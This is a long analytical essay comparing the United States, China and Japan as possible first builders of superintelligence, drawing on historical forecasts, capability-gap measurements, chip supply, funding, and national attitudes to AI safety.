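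Of the forecasts made at the time, the closest to the outcome was by John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy (1983), in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, called the parallel logic machine a straightforward engineering task that would almost certainly succeed. He was much more doubtful about achieving intelligence, because common sense required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was. He took some account of nationality, noting that the Japanese had contributed little to that subject. But he based his forecast mostly on which problems were still unsolved and who was working on them, and for the same reason he thought an American crash programme modelled on the Apollo moon landings would be a disaster.

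The project also changed the research culture that was supposed to explain its results. Evan Tick, an American who worked at ICOT in the late 1980s, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that the project got engineers from rival companies talking to one another and to universities, introduced them to email, and produced an unusual number of PhDs. Several members left their employers for other companies or universities, at a time when Japanese engineers normally stayed with one company for life. Tick admitted that larger forces in Japan were contributing to the same changes. Still, a 1982 description of Japanese research culture would have needed revising before the project ended.

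### Goertzel in Xiamen

In the summer of 2009 Goertzel spent four weeks in China, where he organised a summer school on AGI and worked with Hugo de Garis's laboratory in Xiamen. De Garis had been telling him that China had great potential for AGI research, and Goertzel wanted to see for himself. In their planned "China Brain", Goertzel's OpenCog would handle thinking, and a neural network designed by a process resembling biological evolution would handle perception and action.

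Goertzel came home thinking that de Garis was probably right. In *Will China Build AGI First?* he listed the country's advantages. Its economy was growing through a world recession, its students and researchers worked long hours, and its universities taught advanced mathematics very well. The government wanted to show off its technological strength and could quickly move a great deal of money once it decided to. Skilled labour was cheap. China had never had an "AI winter", one of the periods when Western funders lost faith in AI and cut its budget, so AI had the same standing there as any other advanced technology.

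He also saw serious weaknesses. Chinese universities trained people in narrow disciplines, while AGI needed knowledge from many fields. The country had little experience managing complex software projects in the flexible way he considered essential. Junior researchers often did not feel free to criticise the ideas of people with higher status, and restrictions on travel and websites cut Chinese researchers off from colleagues abroad.

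His solution was to recruit foreign research leaders. They would bring management skills and connections, and they could disrupt a Chinese department in ways that a Chinese colleague could not get away with. If China attracted enough of them, it might leap ahead of every other country. He predicted that if it never took the lead, it would be because it had failed to recruit and keep a critical mass of them. He knew this would be hard, because salaries were low, spouses would struggle to find work, and some researchers would dislike the political system or fear for their careers. He also had a personal stake, as he was discussing funding with Chinese universities and thinking of moving there himself.

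### How the factors held up

The claims about mathematics teaching have held up best. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model came close to the best American systems in January 2025, has a team trained largely at Chinese universities. This counts against Goertzel's prediction, because the strengths he saw in Chinese students were enough to get them at least close to the leading systems without foreigners in charge.

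The record on central funding is mixed. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes relevant work at some 30 organisations and finds the state involved everywhere. So Goertzel was right that the government might decide to back AI heavily. But DeepSeek was funded by the hedge fund it grew out of, not by a national AGI project. The state may have contributed most through the universities that trained DeepSeek's staff.

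Economic growth and long working hours were never good predictors of which country would lead in AI. Japan had both in 1983, when Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* described Fuchi's team working up to 16 hours a day, but it did not go on to lead. The absence of an AI winter stopped being an advantage once AI worked well enough to attract American investors. Cheap labour matters less now that developers spend so much on chips and compete for a few highly paid researchers.

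The supposed weakness in software management did not last. By 2021 the Chinese search company Baidu and a partner laboratory had trained a language model with 260 billion parameters, which takes a great deal of engineering and coordination. Narrow academic training also mattered less than Goertzel expected, partly because he imagined a system assembled from ideas about many aspects of the mind. The systems that later succeeded learned mostly from huge amounts of text, and building them relied heavily on mathematics, computer science and engineering, which Chinese universities taught well.

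Deference is harder to judge from outside. In a comment on Goertzel's post, a former operations director of an outsourcing company in China wrote that lack of creativity was a big weakness of Chinese programmers. Goertzel replied that he had thought the same of the graduate students until he got to know them better and found that they had plenty of ideas but were shy about sharing them. If four weeks were enough to change his mind, visitors' impressions of a research culture are probably unreliable.

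Chinese researchers did face isolation, and the government still blocks many foreign websites. But Hannas and colleagues conclude that virtually all Chinese technology programmes benefit from foreign know-how. Chinese researchers could read foreign papers and use foreign code without working alongside the people who wrote them. Goertzel was right that China needed ideas from abroad, but he overestimated how many foreigners would have to move there to supply them.

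His prediction looks correct on the surface, since China's best models are some months behind the best American ones and few foreigners run its AI laboratories. But a team trained mostly in China closed much of the gap, and a common explanation for the rest is a shortage of advanced chips, which was not among his factors. The Xiamen laboratory had little to do with this. De Garis retired in 2010, and China's leading companies went on to train language models instead of building artificial brains.

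### Experts in 2017 and Goertzel in 2021

Later forecasters also disagreed. For Axios' *The war to create the singularity*, a reporter asked four experts in 2017 which country would build superhuman AI first. Andrew Moore, who ran the computer science school at Carnegie Mellon, and the entrepreneur Azeem Azhar expected it to be China. Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, said the United States. The article reports no choice by the fourth, the inventor Dean Kamen.

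Bremmer's reasons were partly cultural. He praised American universities and companies, and argued that groundbreaking AI would probably come from combining insights from many fields, which Beijing would struggle to do. Goertzel had worried about the same thing in 2009. Bremmer's choice looks better than Moore's so far, but his reasoning may not be better. Google researchers invented the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017 while working on machine translation, a fairly specialised problem. Moore thought that strong AI would need a wild new idea, and he put the chance of one at about 5 per cent in any decade. Many people now believe that the idea was already in print, or about to be, when he wrote.

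Goertzel had changed his mind by January 2021. He had lived in Hong Kong for nine years and had met teams interested in AGI at Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, as well as leading professors in Beijing and Shanghai. He wrote that he had looked moderately hard for evidence that China was urgently pursuing AGI and had found none. China had no equivalent of DeepMind or OpenAI, he said, and he saw nothing in hiring patterns to suggest a large secret project. He again explained this by culture, writing that Chinese culture valued stability above all else and that AGI scared the government, which wanted narrow systems it could control.

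The same man used Chinese culture to explain why China might win and, eleven years later, why it was hardly competing. He knew the country much better the second time, but his assessment was soon out of date again. In June 2021 Alibaba's research academy announced a trillion-parameter model and said it aimed to make it the world's leading AGI model. DeepSeek released R1 less than four years later.

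Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hannas and colleagues avoid the term AGI and count any work towards software that can act with more autonomy in unfamiliar situations. They also relied partly on organisations' stated aims, and a company can announce a goal without making much progress towards it. Goertzel was looking for something more specific. He may well have been right that it was absent in 2020, but he was wrong to treat its absence as a lasting feature of the country.

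### Why averages predict poorly

Each of these forecasts described a typical researcher or laboratory, but the first developer will almost certainly be unusual. To be first, a country needs only one organisation with the right people, money and approach, and that organisation may be nothing like the country's typical laboratory.

Imagine two countries with 100 AI laboratories each, and suppose that only a laboratory with a rare working culture can get to the front. In country A, 4 per cent of laboratories have that culture. In country B, only 2 per cent do. If laboratories acquire it independently, the chance that a country has at least one is

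$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where $p$ is the share of suitable laboratories and $n$ is the number of laboratories. That gives 98 per cent for A and 87 per cent for B. Country A is twice as well suited on average, yet both will probably have a contender. The numbers are invented, and the calculation fails if something holds back every laboratory in a country at once, as a shortage of chips can. Conditions of that kind ought to be better predictors than whether students argue with their professors.

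Two cases are very little evidence, however. If forecasts based on research culture were right half the time, which would be a good record with several countries to choose from, two independent ones would still both fail a quarter of the time. These two are also not a random sample, because people remember bold predictions about famous projects and forget the dull ones that came true. It is also unclear whether either forecast failed completely. Nobody had built AGI when the Fifth Generation project ended, so no other country had beaten Japan, and China could still be first.

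## Which country is likely to build superintelligence first?

The United States is most likely to build superintelligence first. China also has a serious chance, and Japan is far behind both. At the end of 2026, the best public Chinese models are two to nine months behind the best American ones, depending on who measures the gap and how. The American advantages in advanced chips and money are much larger than a few months' lead suggests, so the forecast depends on how much those inputs matter and for how long.

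### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the gap between American and Chinese models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch takes the best Chinese model, finds the first American model that did as well, and counts the months between their releases. Every leading model on the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

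For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 seven and a half months earlier. But the margin of error on DeepSeek's score runs from about 141 to 147. The low end would match o3-mini, which was ten months old, and the high end would nearly match Grok 4, which was less than five months old. The gap could therefore be anywhere from about five to ten months.

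The US government makes its own measurements at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, using a method from educational testing. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ solves } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results together. It reports ability on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The American model closest to DeepSeek's in ability was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

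### Why the measurements disagree

DeepSeek's own report made V4 Pro look about as good as American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, CAISI found that V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

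Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the same pattern, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Tveit Ihle thinks that Chinese developers train their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that the gap is widening on CAISI's chart but holding steady on an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. The warning is fair, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and a Norwegian researcher found much the same gap. Private tests also don't always favour American models. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Zhipu released in June, beat the two-month-old ChatGPT 5.5 on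 a new test of office work that GLM-5.2 could not have trained for.

Measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI in months is more informative than measuring it as a percentage. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3 per cent this autumn, because a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on a set of tests called LiveBench and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. But DeepSeek's model also lost about 14 per cent more marks (18.9 against 16.6). As scores approach the maximum, even a large difference in ability can produce only a small difference in score.

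Artificial Analysis publishes two indexes that give quite different impressions of the gap between American and Chinese models. On its main index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka used the other index, which keeps its tests fixed so that old and new models can be compared. On that index the two models scored 368 and 337, as HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters and 93 days behind on 3 December. Neither it nor the American model it had matched changed in between, but the lag grew because another 29 days passed without a better Chinese model.

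It isn't obvious which index to prefer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every test reflects the period when it was made, and that using one set of tests for all models is a mistake. An old test may be too easy to separate the best models, while a new one may focus on whatever the leading companies have just learned to do, which would make a follower look worse than it is.

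Each month of a lead also represents more progress than it used to, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3*. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 9.4 ECI points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been on average four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. The gap in months has roughly halved, but the gap in points has shrunk by only about 15 per cent, because the leading models are improving faster.

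Public opinion moves more than any of these measurements. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's lead might have collapsed, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. A week after the release, the British and American institutes that test AI systems published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it got to step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models got to step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind overall.

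Hacking is one of the better-measured abilities. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the British institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 at the upper end of that range.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that the company gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026. A company close to superintelligence might not show its best system to anyone. Chinese companies could hide theirs too, but they have less computing power to spare for models that earn no money. The comparisons are therefore more likely to underestimate the American lead than to overestimate it. A reasonable estimate of the true lead is five to eight months.

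### Chips and total computing power

American companies design the most powerful AI chips, and the US government restricts sales to China of both these chips and the machines that make them. China has no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, and cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. According to an analysis of the two companies' plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The American side also has the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Huawei's individual chips are slower too. Tom's Hardware compares its forthcoming Ascend 950DT, which can do 2,000 trillion low-precision calculations a second, with an Nvidia chip that can do 50,000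 trillion and moves data to and from its memory about five times as fast. A developer can compensate by using more chips, but only if Huawei can make enough of them.

Chinese companies have partly got round the problem by using American chips. US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved another $3 billion of chips through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models in South-East Asian data centres, which was legal because American law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use. The US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote use this autumn, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models as a result.

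If the United States closed these routes, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry, according to a study that Anthropic cites. Anthropic wants this to happen, and its paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the US government tightens the rules on chips and on copying American models, and American systems are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the government does not act, and Chinese systems are only a few months behind and more widely used.

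Anthropic sells models that compete with cheap Chinese ones, so it would profit from the rules it recommends. Its evidence that chips are scarce in China is still fairly good, because executives at Chinese AI companies complain of the shortage too. The forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead has much less support, since the restrictions so far have left a gap of well under a year.

A large advantage in chips doesn't necessarily produce an equally large lead in capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took roughly 16 times as many calculations to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but it scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index to Kimi's 145. Grok 4 may have taken more than 100 times as many as Kimi, and scored only 147. The American figures are speculative, since the companies don't publish them. On this evidence, a large advantage in computing power gives a lead of several months.

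However, Kimi K2 Thinking came out months after the two American models. A follower knows which ideas worked and can skip many of the experiments that failed. It may also copy a leader's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Both advantages disappear once the follower catches up. Chinese companies have shown that they can stay close to the leaders with little computing power, but taking the lead with so little is harder.

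The advantage would also grow if AI systems took over AI research. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and automated researchers would also need it to run. Anthropic expects more computing power to produce better algorithms, which would make that computing power more productive. This seems plausible, unless the diminishing returns that Chalmers considered set in early.

### Money, people, electricity and data

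Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. This 23-to-one ratio leaves out Chinese state funds. One of these, worth about $8 billion, supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Even if the fund spent all its money in one year, the ratio would be about 14 to one.

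Chinese companies will also find it harder to fund research from sales. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's AI industry might stay unprofitable until 2030, because more than 1,100 language models are competing in a price war. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees the number of companies as an advantage, contrasting three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones. Having more companies does improve the odds of one exceptional team, but they share a small supply of chips, so a team with a brilliant idea may not have enough to try it on a large scale.

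Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in December 2026 that Americans overrate several of China's supposed advantages, including its large supply of engineers. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, and Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. DeepSeek's small team still produced R1, so headcount is a poor guide to results. Salaries matter more when companies in both countries want the same few researchers, and most Chinese researchers who work in America have stayed there.

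China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian's first objection, that China generates less per person, is weak because electricity doesn't have to be divided equally among users. The stronger objection is that cheap power can't make up for a shortage of chips, although it helps a company that has to use many inefficient ones. If China learned to mass-produce good chips while American companies were waiting years for power stations, though, electricity would become one of its biggest advantages.

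American and Chinese developers start with largely the same training data, because the first stage of training relies mainly on web content, and only about 1.1 per cent of that is in Chinese. People who believe China has a data advantage point to its enormous population and its surveillance system. But WeChat and other Chinese platforms keep outsiders away from their data, and Chinese companies have little reason to share with one another.

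Much of the recent progress has come from a later stage called post-training, in which a model practises particular tasks and gets feedback. Qian cites an estimate that post-training used about 5 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and is projected to use 55 per cent in late 2026. Post-training depends on carefully built exercises, such as programming problems with automatic checks, so footage from street cameras is of little help. China's industry for making these exercises is young, and its AI companies still buy some of them.

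Qian asked whether China would pull ahead if American companies slowed down for a while, so the argument covers a few years at most. Over ten or fifteen years, new power stations and a new generation of engineers could matter much more.

### What each side is trying to build

The leading American companies say they want to build superintelligence, or something close to it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was shifting its goal from AGI to superintelligence, and Meta named a division after it that summer. The US government helps by restricting chip exports and promoting American AI abroad, but it has not announced a national project to build superintelligence.

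Some Chinese companies have the same goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company is working towards AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the goal, with self-improving systems as the last stage before superintelligence. According to The Decoder, Chinese developers, like OpenAI and Anthropic, also say their models already speed up their research.

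The Chinese state seems more interested in using AI widely. Its "AI+" policy, set out in August 2025, is meant to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and gives high priority to robots. According to DW, Chinese companies have concentrated on "good enough" models that anyone can download, partly because they couldn't get the chips for anything better. A country could gain a great deal from this strategy without building the most capable system.

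But the two aims overlap. Companies that sell AI to factories earn money for research, and the government also wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The government could change its priorities quickly if it thought superintelligence was close, for instance by ordering several companies to pool their chips. It would then need to catch up, with fewer chips, to American companies that had been working on the problem for years.

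### Japan

Japan has good researchers and an important part of the chip industry, but no company close to building the most advanced AI models. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented companies trying to build them.

The best-known Japanese developer is Sakana AI, founded in Tokyo in 2023. Its co-founder Llion Jones helped invent the transformer. The company looks for methods that need little computing power, such as combining existing models through a process that imitates evolution. In 2024 it presented The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas for machine-learning research, runs the experiments and writes up the results. In 2025 it described a programming agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that score better.

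This work is closer to an intelligence explosion than anything in the Fifth Generation project. However, both systems relied on language models that other companies had trained, most of them American. The agent changed only the software around the model. Sakana raised about $135 million in November 2025, a large sum for a Japanese start-up but less than a thousandth of that year's private investment in American AI.

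Larger Japanese companies train their own models. The telephone company NTT has tsuzumi, Preferred Networks has PLaMo, and a subsidiary of SoftBank has Sarashina. Their main selling points are good Japanese and control over private data. In late 2025 the Japanese press reported that the government planned to spend about a trillion yen (more than $6 billion) over five years on a domestic model with roughly a trillion parameters, partly for use in robots. That is more than ten times the budget of the Fifth Generation project, without adjusting for inflation. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 already has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the plan would do more for Japan's independence than for its chance of being first.

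Japan's supercomputers are less useful for building superintelligence than their fame suggests. Fugaku, in Kobe, was the fastest in the world from 2020 to 2022, but its designers built it for scientific simulation, with general-purpose processors instead of AI chips. In 2024, researchers used it to train a language model with 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models had by then. Its successor, which will use Nvidia chips, is due around 2030.

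The government has also put well over a trillion yen into Rapidus, a company that plans to make very advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027. Even if Rapidus succeeds, it will probably make many of those chips for foreign customers. Japanese firms already supply machines and chemicals that chipmakers everywhere depend on. This gives the government some power to slow other countries down, especially China, but it doesn't help Japan build superintelligence.

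The chance that Japan will build superintelligence first is probably below 1 per cent. No well-funded project has publicly set out to build it there. Masayoshi Son, the wealthy founder of SoftBank, has called superintelligence his life's mission, but he has put most of his AI investment into American companies.

### Forecasts

Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach a given level of capability, but seldom where. Most predictions that mention countries are about who will have the best model in the next year or two. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said at the same event that the gap might be widening.

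Tang was more optimistic by June, after releasing GLM-5.2. When Elon Musk predicted that China would match the best American model at the time, Claude Fable 5, by early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 within five months on the fixed index that Raschka uses, so Tang was right by that measure. But the American companies had also improved their models by then, so overtaking Fable 5 did not by itself put China in the lead.

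In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, an American company builds superintelligence first and a Chinese company follows a few months later. Neither of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 puts China clearly ahead in model quality, but the company warns that China could overtake the United States if the US government fails to act.

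A simple calculation turns the present gap into a probability. Suppose that the United States is now $\mu$ months ahead, and that the lead drifts at random, with a typical change of $s$ months over one year. If superintelligence arrives in $t$ years, then

$$P(\text{China first}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-\mu}{s\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Epoch average gives $\mu = 7$. If $s = 4$, which is a guess, China's chance is about 11 per cent if superintelligence arrives in two years and 27 per cent if it takes eight. People who expect it soon should therefore be more confident that it will be American.

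The calculation leaves out China's shortage of chips, which should make the gap more likely to widen than to close. It also leaves out any deliberate American slowdown, which would help China. A reasonable estimate that accounts for both is about 85 per cent for the United States and 13 per cent for China, with the remaining 2 per cent covering Japan, every other country and joint projects. China's chance would be a good deal higher if superintelligence arrived only in the 2040s.

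The American figure is slightly ambiguous because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Epoch AI lists its models as both American and British. The estimate counts them as American because an American company owns the laboratory and most of its computing power.

### What could change the order

A new algorithm that needed very little computing power would remove the main American advantage. A small laboratory anywhere could then be first, and even Japan's chance would rise. Human brains run on about 20 watts, so it is physically possible for intelligence to use little power.

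A better algorithm also helps a country with more chips, once that country learns about it. If the United States has 11 times as much computing power as China, a Chinese company needs algorithms that are 11 times as efficient to draw level. If algorithms everywhere become five times as efficient each year, the company would have to be about a year and a half ahead of American researchers ($\ln 11 / \ln 5 \approx 1.5$) and keep its methods secret. A Chinese company could be first much more easily if it discovered how to build superintelligence with the chips it already owned. Extra American chips would then be no help until somebody in America made the same discovery.

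Policy could change the order too. The US government could let Nvidia sell its best chips to China, which would help Chinese companies within months. It could also hold its own companies back. In June 2026 it banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everyone. A government willing to restrict the use of a model might also stop a training run. A financial crash could also change the order, because American companies depend so heavily on private investors that it would hurt them more than it would hurt any rival with state funding.

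A war over Taiwan could change which country builds superintelligence first, since a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. The war would not obviously favour China. Stewart reports research by Epoch AI that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply, and American companies would also start with far more chips installed. The United States would keep its advantage if the computing power available at the start of the war were enough to build superintelligence. But if superintelligence needed several more generations of chips, the country that rebuilt its factories first might get there first.

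## How do American, Chinese and Japanese developers and governments treat safety?

American companies publish more about safety than Chinese or Japanese ones do, and Western donors pay for most of the independent research. The Chinese government supervises AI companies much more closely than the US government does, but mainly to control the content their products generate. The Japanese government asks companies to cooperate and doesn't fine them if they refuse. However, China is calm about superintelligence partly because it is behind, so some of these differences would probably shrink if a Chinese company took the lead.

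### What people believe

Many people in China think superintelligence is dangerous but should still be developed. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey of 1,032 people in China from the summer of 2021. The survey used "strong AI" to cover both human-level AI and superintelligence. About 68 per cent of respondents thought it would pose an existential risk, and 77 per cent thought people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 per cent held both views (68 + 77 − 100). Both figures were slightly higher among 63 respondents with honours from Chinese AI and computing societies.

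Several founders of American AI companies have also warned that the technology might kill everyone and gone on building it. The Chinese survey is a rough guide to what developers there think, because anyone could answer through a link that the researchers shared on WeChat, and only 29 per cent of respondents worked in AI. Those who did were less likely than the others to see an existential risk. A respondent who answered yes might have had in mind a risk of 1 per cent or 50 per cent. The 2,778 experts in the 2023 survey gave probabilities instead, with a median of 5 per cent for an outcome as bad as human extinction.

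Survey findings conflict on which country's researchers expect advanced AI sooner. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would outperform people at every task. Those who had studied in Asia gave even odds of this happening within 30 years, and those who had studied in North America within 74. Zeng and Sun concluded instead that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts. But their comparison relies on a figure of about 90 per cent, which is the share of people who gave any answer other than "never", including "after 2120".

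The Chinese public is more optimistic about AI than the American public. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 35 per cent of Americans and 42 per cent of Japanese. Such comparisons need some care. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* points out that an earlier international poll left out Xinjiang and Tibet, and that far more Chinese than American respondents answered "don't know". People who like AI may also want strict rules for it. Zeng told TIME (2023) that 91 per cent of respondents to another of his Chinese surveys supported mandatory safety and ethics frameworks.

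Public figures differ more than survey respondents do. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The China analyst Kyle Chan quotes this line in *China is scared of AI* (2026) and observes that Chinese leaders and AI founders don't talk that way. He thinks they worry more about deepfakes of politicians, emotional dependence on chatbots and social unrest.

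Zeng is an exception. On 30 September 2026 he argued in Study Times, a newspaper that the Communist Party's main academy publishes for officials, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is certain to be controllable. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that he warned of a "Chernobyl moment" and asked for humans to stay involved in any self-improvement by AI. He had made a similar case in February in an interview that China Daily published as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that his views weren't necessarily the newspaper's. Zeng runs a safety institute under the Beijing city government, so he is not a dissident. But in May the party's best-known journal, Qiushi, published Yu's *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), which emphasised faster AI development as a strategic question for the country.

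More and more Chinese scientists consider self-improving AI a promising way to reach AGI. But most don't expect the rapid, software-driven intelligence explosion that many people in Silicon Valley do, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Someone who expects gradual improvement has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control.

Some Chinese developers are more afraid of American companies than of AI itself. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run models quickly, published an essay in September about how humans might live with superhuman AI. He expected AI to match his work within a year. He kept working because he believed other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, and because he dreaded a future in which Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI. ChinaTalk found that Chinese readers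 overwhelmingly supported him. They fear that whoever controls an obedient AI will use it to do harm, and many Americans have the same fear about Beijing.

In Japan, the loudest voice on superintelligence is Masayoshi Son's, and he talks about it mainly as an opportunity.

### Religion and popular culture

People often explain these attitudes by religion or popular culture. They say that in Japan, Shinto finds spirits in ordinary objects and children grow up with friendly robots such as Astro Boy, while Americans grow up with the Terminator. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) includes a similar claim, that Chinese culture sees AI as part of nature, not as a destructive force. In *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, Liu and Tan (2026) explain Chinese technology policy through the ancient ideal of rule by a sage-king, with AI as a means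 of reaching an ideal society called *datong*.

Japan is a good test of this theory because it shares a lot of Buddhist and Confucian tradition with China. If tradition explained attitudes to AI, Japanese people should answer polls much as Chinese people do, but in the Ipsos poll they answered more like Americans. Saudi Arabia and India gave the answers closest to China's. Their religions are very different from China's, but they have also changed enormously within living memory.

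Studies of attitudes toward robots don't support the theory either. In the mid-2000s, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave a questionnaire about robots to 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. The sample was unusual, though, because about half the respondents came from online groups for fans of Sony's robot dog. Karl MacDorman and colleagues later compared lecturers at a Japanese and an American university, using a test of how quickly people pair one idea with another. Both groups more readily associated pleasant things with humans than with robots, and weapons with robots than with humans.

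Religion also changes too slowly to explain recent events. Chinese researchers published a couple of papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by the middle of 2026. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China that July. According to the show notes for his episode *Nathan Goes to China*, he asked around and found nobody working on an AI with Confucian values. One professor told him that they were all engineers and had never studied traditional philosophy.

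There are simpler explanations for the lack of public worry about AI in China. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and that China has no independent trade unions, which in the West are among the loudest critics of AI. Some Chinese parents let their children use AI toys because they trust the government to keep the toys harmless. Many scholars and investors also attributed their faith in technology to the country's rapid modernisation. Censorship also makes polls less reliable, because people who rarely see a worry in print may not mention it to a pollster.

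### Money

Independent safety research in the West depends heavily on private donors. In October 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and predicted that they would give more than $1 billion in 2027, after stock market listings made more people at AI companies rich. Independent safety groups in China get almost no funding.

A shortage of rich people doesn't explain why Chinese donors give so little to AI safety. American billionaires have about four times as much wealth in total as Chinese ones ($8.4 trillion among 989 people, against $2.2 trillion among 539), but Americans gave 27 times as much to charity in 2023 ($557 billion against $21 billion). If Chinese donors gave the same share of their donations to AI safety as American donors do, Chinese groups would receive $9 million to $22 million a year, assuming all Western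 donations to AI safety come from Americans. That would pay for a decent number of researchers at Chinese salaries.

Chinese law makes it hard to fund independent AI safety research through charity. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and places all charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Donors can safely support hospitals and schools, which together receive more than 60 per cent of donations. A small group that wants to study whether AI will escape human control doesn't have the same official approval, and it might also have to criticise companies that the government is promoting.

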